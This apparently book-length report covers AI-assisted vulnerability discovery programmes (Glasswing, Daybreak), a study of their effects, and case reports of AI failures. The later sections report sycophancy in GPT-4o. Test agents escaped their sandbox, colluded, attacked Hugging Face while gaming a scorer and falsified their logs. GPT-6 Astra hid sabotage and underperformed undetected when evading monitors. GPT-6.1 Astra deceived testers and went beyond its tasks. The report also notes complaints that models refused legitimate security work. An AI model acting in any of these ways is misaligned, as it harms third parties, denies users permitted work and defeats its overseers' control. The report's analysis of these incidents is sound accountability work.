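Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the model Claude Mythos Preview as better than all but the most skilled people at finding software flaws and turning them into working attacks. The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. It also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting the problem.

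Anthropic did not plan to release Mythos Preview to the public, because it had no safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. In June the company expected many rivals to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, so withholding the model would protect people only temporarily. It used the time to give the model to organisations whose software many others depend on.

Anthropic counted twelve launch partners, including itself: the large software and cloud companies Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services; the chip and network equipment makers NVIDIA, Cisco and Broadcom; the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. The credits pay for searches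 but not for the people who check the results and write the fixes, who soon became the bottleneck.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in June that about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, would join the programme. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that in August the company gave more defenders access to a newer model's cybersecurity abilities and offered open-source developers $35 million in credits.

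The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) describes how Anthropic replaced this arrangement in October with three levels of access. Defense Access is for work such as responding to break-ins and analysing malicious software, and individuals, including open-source maintainers, can apply for it. Red Team Access also covers authorised attacks to test systems. Specialized Access has the fewest safeguards, and Glasswing members moved to it.

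Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 cyberattack tasks at different levels of access. Its safeguards blocked all 50 tasks for ordinary customers, 46 for users with Defense Access, and none for users with Red Team Access. With Red Team Access, the model completed 34 tasks, the same number as without safeguards.

Project Glasswing fits Ovadya's sense of violet teaming. Anthropic found that its model could cause harm far beyond Anthropic's own products, then helped other organisations use the same model to defend themselves. Anthropic's announcements of the programme do not use the term, so this classification is based on the programme's features. The work on open-source software fits best, because that software is a public good. A partner that repairs its own product also protects its customers, but this is closer to ordinary product security.

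### Companies with and without the model

Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, used public records of software flaws to estimate the effect of early access. When someone discloses a flaw, usually with a repair, it normally receives an identifier in an international register. The register shows which company's product has the flaw and when the flaw became public. Other catalogues record whether attackers have used it.

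Mosk compares 13 Glasswing firms (the launch partners and IBM, which joined in May) with 267 Chinese firms from October 2025 to September 2026. The Chinese firms could not join Glasswing because Anthropic's terms barred Chinese-controlled companies for the whole period. The study needed a comparison group because public AI models were also improving and companies everywhere were finding more flaws, so simply comparing counts before and after April would mislead.

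The method compares the growth in disclosures at companies with access and companies without it. As an invented example, suppose monthly disclosures rose from 20 to 66 at companies with access and from 10 to 15 at companies without it. Disclosures grew by a factor of 3.3 in the first group and 1.5 in the second. If both groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate, access multiplied disclosures by 3.3 / 1.5 = 2.2.

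Mosk estimates this factor with a regression on logarithms, which turn ratios into differences:

log(1 + N) = firm effect + month effect + β × access

N is the number of flaws disclosed in a firm's products in a month. The firm effect accounts for lasting differences between firms, such as Microsoft's size, and the month effect accounts for changes common to all firms. Access is 1 for a Glasswing firm once it has the model and 0 otherwise. The estimate of β is 0.784. Undoing the logarithm gives e^0.784 ≈ 2.19, so access was associated with an increase of about 119% in the number of flaws disclosed per month.

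The factor applies to one plus the number of flaws a firm discloses in a month, because some firms disclose none in a given month and zero has no logarithm. Glasswing firms each disclosed an average of 29 flaws a month before the launch, so the estimated increase is 30 × 1.19, or about 36 flaws a month per firm. The estimate is uncertain because there are only 13 firms. A test designed for small groups gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1.4 to 3.4 for the factor.

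The result depends on the assumption that disclosures by the two groups would have grown at similar rates without early access. Mosk found no sign that the groups were diverging before early access began in March, and a test using a false start date a year earlier showed no effect. Mosk also looked for a tightening of Chinese disclosure rules, which would have exaggerated the gap, and found none. The Glasswing firms disclosed both severe and minor flaws, and disclosures of high-impact flaws rose by a factor of 2.5.

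The totals for individual companies show how unevenly the increase was spread:

| Company | Group | Flaws a month, January 2024 to March 2026 | April and May 2026 | June to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Glasswing | 100 | 178 | 592 |
| Google | Glasswing | 70 | 267 | 671 |
| Apple | Glasswing | 56 | 59 | 129 |
| Linux Foundation | Glasswing | 9 | 13 | 10 |
| Huawei | Chinese | 19 | 16 | 12 |
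| Tenda | Chinese | 42 | 49 | 30 |
| Oracle | Other large firm | 28 | 67 | 719 |

When Mosk added nine Russian firms in a separate check, the estimate stayed at 0.785. Those firms had only ten recorded flaws between them in the period.

### How much of the increase came from early access

A more demanding check compares the Glasswing firms with 26 large firms outside China that were not launch partners, such as Oracle, Adobe and Intel. These resemble the Glasswing firms more closely than Chinese router makers do. The coefficient in this check is only 0.339, a factor of 1.4, and the usual margin of error includes no effect.

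There are two good reasons for the smaller number. First, Mosk had to end this comparison in May, before any of the 26 could join in the June expansion, and the effect in the comparison with Chinese firms was also smaller in the first two months than later. Second, the group of 26 seems to include at least one company that already had the model, Cloudflare, which had found 2,000 bugs with Mythos Preview according to the May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Including users of the model in the comparison group makes the model look less useful than it is.

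The factor of 2.19 probably overstates the effect of early access. The Glasswing firms could also buy Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released publicly in February and which Chinese firms could not use. When Mosk allowed for a separate change starting in February, the coefficient for Mythos Preview fell to 0.486, a factor of 1.6. This estimate still does not fully separate the effects of the two models, because many partners were already using Mythos Preview in March.

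The Glasswing firms had other advantages. By August, Cisco, CrowdStrike, IBM and Palo Alto Networks were also partners in OpenAI's programme for defenders. The main comparison is therefore between companies that could use a range of American models and companies that could use none. Mythos Preview accounts for part of the gap, perhaps most of it, but Mosk cannot determine exactly how much.

Anthropic chose partners with large security teams and a lot of widely used code, the companies most able to benefit. A small software firm given the same model should not expect to disclose an extra 36 flaws a month.

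Companies also disclose only some of the flaws they find. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs but averaged only about one flaw a month in the register over the summer. A company that runs software on its own servers can repair it without telling anyone. Partners that sell software may also have been holding back flaws they had not yet repaired. In October Anthropic reported at least 129,000 verified flaws found through Glasswing between April and July, according to The Hacker News. The 13 firms in Mosk's study disclosed roughly 9,000 flaws in the six months after the launch, including those they would have found anyway.

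### Repairs and attacks

Finding more flaws could have overwhelmed the engineers who repair them. Mosk tested this with reports from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes outsiders' findings to software makers and records when a repair appears. Glasswing firms took no longer than before to repair these flaws, and the estimate rules out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributors, which package open-source programs for users, also repaired flaws as quickly as before, with a median of one day after publication.

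These measures cover only disclosed flaws, and the Zero Day Initiative normally publishes flaws after the maker has a repair ready. The figures would therefore miss even a large backlog of unrepaired flaws at a company. Mosk suggests that such backlogs may exist, because partners had found far more flaws than they had published.

After the launch, the share of the Glasswing firms' flaws that attackers used within a month of publication fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to Chinese firms. That is about two thirds of the pre-launch share of 1.4%, but the result is weaker than it sounds. Most of the fall came from zero-days, which are flaws already under attack when they become public.

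However, the number of flaws that attackers used did not change. The share of disclosed flaws that they used could still fall if companies disclosed more flaws. In a hypothetical case, attackers use 6 of 400 disclosed flaws, or 1.5%. If companies then disclose 1,200 and attackers still use 6, the share falls to 0.5%, but nobody is any safer from those six. Mosk calls this dilution and describes the decline as suggestive, not established.

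Companies often learn of a zero-day because they detect an attack, whereas a model that scans code finds flaws whether or not anyone is exploiting them. Adding many flaws found by scanning to the total will therefore lower the share that are zero-days, even if attackers exploit as many flaws as before.

The lack of an increase in attacks is still reassuring. Each disclosure tells attackers about a weakness, and many users are slow to install fixes, so doubling the disclosures could have led to many more attacks. A standard scoring system also gave the new flaws the same predicted chance of attack as earlier ones. However, because attacks are rare in these data, the counts can rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate increase or decrease.

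A benefit might also take longer to appear. Before the launch, attackers had probably already prepared most of the zero-days they used between April and September. If Glasswing firms removed flaws that attackers would have found in 2027, the number of zero-days should fall that year. Mosk followed flaws for at most three months after publication, which is too short to detect such a fall.

The study also does not measure how many users installed the patches. A hospital still running last year's software gets no protection from a patch Microsoft released in June, and may be worse off because attackers can learn about the flaw from the patch. To estimate how much harm was prevented, researchers would need to know which computers had the patches and how many break-ins their owners suffered.

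Access also changed the work of independent researchers who did not have it. Many of them earn a reward for each valid report of a flaw in another company's software. Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers and teams and estimated that those who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch. They reported about two and a half times as many in the code of other companies outside China, and they were no more likely to stop working. Some protection may therefore have spread to companies without the model. But part of the decline may have begun before the launch, because the figures were already drifting down in 2025.

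### The record for open-source software

Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which volunteers maintain. By 22 May 2026, the model had flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They found that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were as serious as the model had estimated.

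By then, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had repaired 75, or 14%. The company gives three reasons for the low figure. Maintainers were still early in the 90 days they usually get before a flaw becomes public. Some had probably made repairs without announcing them. They also already had more reports than they could handle, including many worthless ones written with AI. Several asked Anthropic to slow down.

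The first explanation has weakened over time. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) examines the public ledger in which Anthropic records its open-source findings. On 2 November, the ledger listed 37,966 findings and 217 repairs. In the previous two months, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 repairs.

Most of the 37,966 findings are only possible flaws, and maintainers cannot repair flaws that nobody has reported to them. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives a more useful breakdown of the 7,349 findings that the ledger lists individually:

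| Status | Findings |
|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers, no repair recorded | 4,866 |
| Repaired | 217 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |

The repair rate is 0.6% for all findings and 4.3% for the 5,083 flaws reported to maintainers. Neither figure is directly comparable with the 14% from May, which covers only serious flaws. Anthropic has since sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for everything at once, and these lower the rate.

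Some repairs also seem to be missing from the ledger. VulnCheck found 442 flaws in the international register that it could credit to Anthropic, more than twice the 217 repairs in the ledger. Flaws usually enter the register together with a repair, so the true number of repairs is probably higher than 217, though it would still be small compared with the number of reports maintainers have received.

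Some reports were not worth the maintainers' time. The maintainer of curl, a program that many other products use to transfer data, received 45 reports from Anthropic. VulnCheck gives results for 34 of them: 19 were not security flaws, six were low-severity flaws, and nine were awaiting a decision. By Anthropic's own count, 94.2% of checked findings prove real. The curl results come from one project, but they show that a particular maintainer can get poor results even when the average is high.

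VulnCheck also notes that attackers have used only 2 of the 442 flaws, and takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. The number could also be low because the programme worked and maintainers fixed flaws before attackers found them.

The number of duplicates rose from two in September to more than 1,600 in November. VulnCheck had warned that the longer a finding goes unrepaired, the more likely somebody else is to find and repair it first. Users would benefit whoever repaired the flaw. But if other defenders can find the same flaws within months, attackers probably can too, which limits the time for repairing the rest.

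### Why large firms and volunteers had different results

The two records can both be accurate because they describe different people doing different work. When Microsoft finds a flaw in Windows, its own staff, who know the code and are paid to do this work, can confirm the flaw, write a fix and send it out with the next monthly update. When Anthropic finds a flaw in a volunteer's project, an outsider has to check it and write a report, and the volunteer has to understand the report and find time to respond.

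Anthropic saw the same difference with another model. In three weeks, business customers repaired more than 2,100 flaws using Claude Opus 4.7 and a tool called Claude Security. Anthropic says this was faster than the open-source work largely because the businesses were repairing their own code.

The Linux Foundation's figures support the same conclusion. The foundation supports open-source projects and was a launch partner, but its disclosures hardly rose, while Google's increased nearly tenfold. Data from one organisation is weak evidence, and the register may not list every flaw in a project under the foundation that supports it.

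The two records also measure different things. Mosk counts flaws that companies have made public, so the study provides little information about unrepaired flaws. Anthropic's ledger counts unrepaired flaws in open-source projects, but Anthropic's partners publish no such list. If Microsoft and Google had to publish every unconfirmed finding, their repair rates might look worse.

A head start helps only defenders who can finish their work before it ends. Finding flaws was the slowest step for the large firms, and Mythos Preview removed it. Volunteer maintainers were already short of time to deal with the flaws they knew about, so faster discovery lengthened their backlog. More credits for the model would not shorten it much unless the model can also write repairs that maintainers trust.

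Anthropic has changed its approach in response. It works with Alpha-Omega, a project that helps maintainers process reports, and in October it launched a scanner that maintainers can request for their own code. Maintainers can decide when to receive the scanner's findings, but they also have to check them. Poireault reports that Anthropic had by then reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws. Paying experienced engineers to repair the most serious flaws would deal with the shortage more directly.

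A provider that wants to protect open-source users could therefore set targets for fixes instead of for flaws found. Reporting 500 flaws with tested fixes would probably do more good than reporting 5,000 without them.

### Firms and countries without access

The comparison that measures the benefit of Glasswing also shows a downside. If companies with access disclosed 2.19 times as many flaws as they would have if their disclosures had grown at the same rate as those of Chinese firms, then Chinese firms fell behind by the same factor. Chinese firms' disclosures still rose, from 157 a month in the six months before the launch to 193 in the six months after. But their products presumably still contained flaws of the kind that Google and Microsoft were now removing, and models able to find those flaws were spreading.

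Chinese firms had their own AI models, but these were weaker. Mythos Preview scored 57.2 on ExploitBench, while GLM-5.2, one of the best Chinese models, scored 21.4. Mosk compares the restriction to an export control, though a private company imposed it.

The customers of the excluded firms bear much of this burden, and many of them live outside China. The Chinese firms in the study include TP-Link, Lenovo and Huawei, whose routers, computers and phones people use in many countries. When attackers exploit Chinese products, they mostly take over routers and cameras and add them to large networks of infected devices. They can use these networks to attack anybody, including the customers of companies that had Mythos Preview.

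The size of the harm is unknown because Mosk measured a gap in disclosures, not a rise in break-ins at excluded firms. Attacks on Chinese products also take longer to detect, with a median of 175 days between a flaw's publication and the first evidence of its use. A study that ended in October 2026 would miss many of these attacks.

Anthropic has a serious reason for the exclusion, because people can use Mythos Preview to attack as well as defend, and a company controlled by a rival state might have to share it. A provider could reduce the harm from the exclusion without sharing the model, by scanning widely used foreign products itself and reporting the flaws to their makers. Researchers outside China can already do this. Some of those who stopped working on Glasswing firms' code seem to have moved to Chinese code, although Mosk's estimate for them is based on few people.

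Exclusion also affects companies in countries that Anthropic does serve. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) observes that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the strongest tools, and that access to models has become a competitive advantage. A small security firm without access may lose customers to a partner that has it, even if the small firm's staff are better. The June expansion and the October access levels reduced this problem but did not remove it, because Defense Access leaves most of the safeguards against attack tasks in place.

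### OpenAI's programmes for defenders

OpenAI also started with a small group and then widened access. In May 2026 it offered GPT-5.5-Cyber, a less restricted version of its model, to approved defenders of critical infrastructure. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) cites a source who considered GPT-5.5-Cyber roughly equal to Mythos Preview. If that is right, Anthropic's partners had been ahead for about a month, though most attackers still could not use either model.

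In August OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber and expanded Daybreak, its access programme for defenders. Many defenders had complained that ordinary models refused legitimate security work, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Defenders cannot use a model to prove that a flaw is dangerous if it refuses to write an attack.

Daybreak has two levels, Blue for general defensive work and Red for specialised tasks such as authorised attacks. OpenAI also works through security companies and consultancies, including Accenture, Sophos and Cloudflare. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) explains that these partners use the models for their customers, who never get direct access. This lets organisations without security engineers benefit from the models and limits the number of people who could misuse them.

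In September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training, technical support and partnerships for organisations that protect essential services. The training and support address the lack of staff that has slowed repairs in open-source projects. How much they help will depend on how the money is divided, because subsidising use of its own model costs OpenAI less than sending engineers to a water company.

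On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised version of GPT-6 Astra. It went first to a small number of approved customers because of concerns about misuse (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*). OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to find flaws and develop repairs while staying within the limits researchers set. These limits matter because OpenAI's earlier models had left their test environment and broken into other systems.

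Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) summarises OpenAI's results. GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 Linux flaws and built working attacks for 948 of them, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla, the browser's maker, rated high-severity. Mozilla began releasing repairs soon after receiving the reports. These repairs are closer to a measure of protection than the Linux figures, which measure the model's capabilities. Mozilla, like the large Glasswing firms, has staff to repair its own software.

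Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release, so its partners had an ability that the public lacked. OpenAI has instead put GPT-6 Astra on general release with stronger safeguards, and it gives approved defenders GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised version with fewer restrictions. Their advantage lasts as long as the public version's safeguards hold and nobody else offers a similar model without them, rather than ending on a release date. Anthropic's October access levels work on the same principle.

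OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a policy blueprint from October 2026, describes the present as a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI can give defenders an advantage. It proposes that governments require developers, companies that host models, and users to secure the systems they control. It also recommends investment in fixing problems that predate AI, such as insecure software and underfunded maintenance. OpenAI sells tools for this work and would profit from some of these measures, but the record for open-source software supports its point about maintenance.

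Mosk's method would be harder to apply to Daybreak. Daybreak's partners serve many customers whose names are not public, so a researcher could not easily tell which organisations had help from the model. OpenAI could make such a study possible by recording when each customer joined, how long the customer took to repair serious flaws before and after joining, and how many break-ins it suffered.

### Harms other than software flaws

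One published example from Glasswing concerns fraud. An attacker took over a bank customer's email account, made phone calls from a disguised number, and tried to obtain a $1.5 million wire transfer. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview helped the bank, a Glasswing partner, detect and stop the transfer.

This is similar to the scam in the email assistant example, and it suggests that a model made available for security work can also protect people from deception. But one success doesn't show how often the model catches fraud. To measure the model's effect, the bank would need to report how many frauds it missed, how many legitimate payments it delayed, and whether the bank's existing checks would have caught this transfer anyway.

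In biology, the Paraphrase Project resembles Glasswing because defenders used the dangerous ability themselves, found gaps in the screening of DNA orders, and then strengthened the screening.

The gains at large software firms may not carry over to fields such as fraud prevention and protecting voters from deception. A software company's repair removes a flaw for every user who installs it, but a fraudster can rewrite a scam message after a bank learns to recognise it. Software makers can also test a repair within minutes, while it may take an election to show whether voters have become harder to deceive. Early access in these fields would have to continue for as long as attackers keep adapting, and its effects would be harder to measure.

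## Case reports of releases stopped and harms missed

Mosk could estimate the effect of early access because some companies had the model and others did not. A single decision to release or withhold a product has no such comparison group, so the evidence is usually a case report, which describes what a company tested, what it found, who made the decision and what happened afterward. Four of the five cases in this section concern OpenAI, which has published long accounts of two of its own failures.

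### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

A longer post-mortem, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the checks before release. Automated tests measured skills such as mathematics, coding and conversation. Safety tests covered malicious users and high-stakes questions, for example about suicide. Experienced staff talked with the model to see how it behaved. Finally, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of users of the old version. The company reserved red teaming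 for its most advanced models and for risky new kinds of product.

The scores were mostly good, and the users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI's staff had discussed sycophancy for some time, but none of the release tests measured it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, although they were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI released the update because it gave more weight to the good results than to the testers' unease, and it now calls this the wrong decision. The post-mortem does not name the people who made the decision.

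The trial with users was a poor check for this fault. OpenAI had begun to use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training, and it used such ratings to judge the trial too. People often like being agreed with, so flattery could help a model both in training and in the trial. The maker of the email assistant would have a similar problem if it judged summaries only by customers' ratings, because customers cannot mark down a summary for leaving out something they never saw.

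The update also combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. It then added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also promised to block releases over faults such as deception or unreliability, even if users liked the product and the only evidence was testers' judgement.

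The post-mortem's account of the sequence of events is fairly convincing, since OpenAI had little to gain by admitting that it had overruled its testers' doubts. It gives no figure for how many people acted on bad advice.

### Grok's sexualised pictures of real people

In early 2026, people used the image tool in Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualised pictures of real people, which caused a scandal. The social network X, where many of the pictures appeared, first limited image generation to paying customers. It then announced a block on edits that put real people in revealing clothes.

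An investigator could not tell from the pictures what testing xAI did before release. xAI may have failed to test for this misuse, which would call for a better assessment. Or it may have found the problem and released the tool anyway, which would call for someone with the authority and the will to stop a release. To find out which happened, an investigator would need the test records and the names of the people who saw them.

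The harm was foreseeable in either case. OpenAI's red teamers had already found gaps in the protections against sexual content in its image generator DALL-E 3. An impact assessment like Microsoft's, which covers people who are not customers, should also have led the team to consider the person in the photograph. Restricting access to paying customers does little to protect that person, because a paying customer can make the same picture.

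### The test that led to an attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could attack computer systems. It used ExploitGym, a test in which an AI agent has to exploit a known software flaw and retrieve hidden data as proof. The models had fewer safeguards than the versions customers use, as is usual in such tests.

Some of the agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from an internal model that the company never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

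The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Hugging Face found that the agents had also accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI says the incident did not affect its own customers' data or services.

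The agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to, while trying to cheat on tasks they could not solve. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Most of the agents had already worked out the hidden data. They kept going because they believed the scoring software would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

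OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem:

| Date | What OpenAI's staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage did not understand its significance |
| 27 June | An alert about suspicious activity | On-call staff decided that the test could continue |
| 4 and 5 July | An internal service failing under the agents' activity | The security team repaired the service, and tests resumed |
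| 19 July | An alert about unusual use of internal accounts | Staff began stopping the tests and linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day |

By 19 July the main attack on Hugging Face had been over for about a week, and Hugging Face had already announced the break-in.

### METR's investigation

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged and about 1,300 records of their reasoning and actions.

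The investigators found that roughly 1,200 agents that should have been working alone had communicated with one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Some recognised that the attack was outside their task and took part anyway. Hugging Face had concluded that the agents were trying to get the test answers, but METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. Hiding the answers more securely would not stop an agent that is trying to deceive the scorer, so the right fix depends on which explanation is correct.

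Agents had falsified some of what they appeared to have done in about 7% of the records that METR examined. All the cases it saw were small in scale, but they suggest that an AI system's own log may not accurately show how it behaved.

OpenAI decided what the investigators would cover, and it left out the earlier incidents in training, the later break-in to its systems, and its plans for repairs. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though METR says that, except where noted, the removals were not important to its conclusions. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. It also relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, though it describes them as often unreliable.

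METR also acknowledges that its researchers knew a report could discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and that this influenced some of their drafting and editing choices. They stand by their conclusions. The report is good evidence of how the agents behaved during the attack, but much weaker evidence of why OpenAI's staff failed to stop them.

### What OpenAI changed

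For two weeks, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models intended for release. The company said in August that it had isolated its test systems more strictly and expanded its monitoring. Monitoring now covers all training and tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools, and adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for that work.

OpenAI also now expects staff to pause the activity after a serious alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, the on-call staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would have needed evidence that it was safe to continue. The company is also clarifying which teams must respond and who may stop or restart a test.

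Training was part of the cause. OpenAI found that its models had sometimes been rewarded after exploiting weaknesses in their environments, which may have taught them to repeat the behavior. The company is now training models to report a broken task or stop safely when they cannot finish.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but the company had used lessons from the incident to improve how it detects such behaviour, so the estimate may not apply to a future incident that looks different.

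### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of the company's poor security practices (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). It accuses OpenAI of breaking the state's unfair competition law by misleading the public about safety, and of creating a public nuisance.

According to Xinhua, the state wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices. It also wants the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, to surrender any profits from those practices and each pay a penalty of $2,500 per violation. The orders would probably affect OpenAI more than the penalties, which could be small for a company of this size. Eighty violations by each defendant would cost $400,000 in total, although a court might count far more violations.

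California alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The state also accuses the company of refusing to give detailed information about the full set (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the lawsuit singles out the company for a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The spokesperson also pointed to the reports and stronger safeguards that followed the incident. California still has to prove its allegations. If the case produces internal records, they could show what METR was not asked to examine, including who saw the early warnings and how they responded.

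### GPT-6 Astra, delayed and released with limits

Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face incident, but OpenAI was preparing it for release at the time. On 7 August the company announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in the model, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI slowed development, paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules, and expanded its tests.

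Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, the test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but some of those flaws might have been in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code, all of which had become public more recently. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the Critical threshold.

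OpenAI now needed safeguards against malicious users and against the model itself. To test for the second danger, it took the hardest ExploitGym tasks and gave the models a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. Without the safeguards used in products, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack those systems in 56% of the tests that imitated the original conditions, while Astra never tried.

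That result probably overstates how much better Astra behaves in general, because OpenAI designed the test around a failure it already knew about and paid special attention to that kind of behaviour when developing Astra. OpenAI reports that in a broader simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra's behaviour raised about half as many serious concerns as Sol's. That is a much smaller improvement than the fall from 56% to zero.

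OpenAI's leadership, which makes such decisions under the company's framework, approved the release with these conditions:

- The model refuses more kinds of cyber request from accounts that OpenAI considers high-risk.
- Monitors check the model's reasoning and actions whenever it uses tools, and can stop it.
- Only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cyber abilities at first.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September to selected organisations. It planned to give paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers access within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The company warned that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security.

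On the day of release, OpenAI also disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include anything incriminating. In tests where OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, Astra could perform badly on request without being detected, and it sometimes hid acts of sabotage from the monitors. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol. The decision to release Astra therefore relied on better behaviour making up for weaker monitoring, which is reasonable only if the tests of behaviour are sound.

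Test results led OpenAI to change when it released Astra, who could use it and what they could use it for. It is much harder to say how many attacks these changes prevented, since attackers whose requests Astra refused could use other models.

### GPT-6.1 Astra, shelved

Less than four weeks later, testing led OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October 2026. Researchers expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), which summarises a report in *The Wall Street Journal*.

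OpenAI shelved a model that, in internal tests, showed what the company considered high levels of deception and would go beyond its assigned task without asking for further directions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Jain's statement on the company's behalf does not establish who made the decision or whether anyone argued for release.

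This is the clearest case in this section of a test stopping a release. OpenAI dropped a planned product because of how the model behaved, even though the model was expected to be more capable than its predecessor. In 2025, the company had promised to block launches over faults such as deception, and it did so in this case.

Outsiders would need more detail to judge the decision, including how often the model deceived testers, because deception in 2% of difficult tasks would be less serious than deception in 40%. They would also need to know what level OpenAI required and whether it set that level before seeing the results, since a company that chooses its standard afterwards can make any decision seem justified.

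Shelving a model protects customers, but the model may still be dangerous inside the company. OpenAI never intended to sell the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. Jain said that OpenAI wanted development to be safe inside the company as well as after release. If OpenAI's staff kept testing GPT-6.1 Astra or using it for their own work, they would still need to restrict what it could access.

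### Why cases cannot measure success

Nobody can say how many people GPT-6.1 Astra would have hurt, because a harm that testing prevents has no victims to count. The number might be large, or it might be close to zero because the product's filters would have caught most of the failures. OpenAI could estimate the number by running the model on a realistic sample of customers' tasks, but would still have to guess how often a failure leads to harm and whether a rival's product would have caused the same harm anyway.

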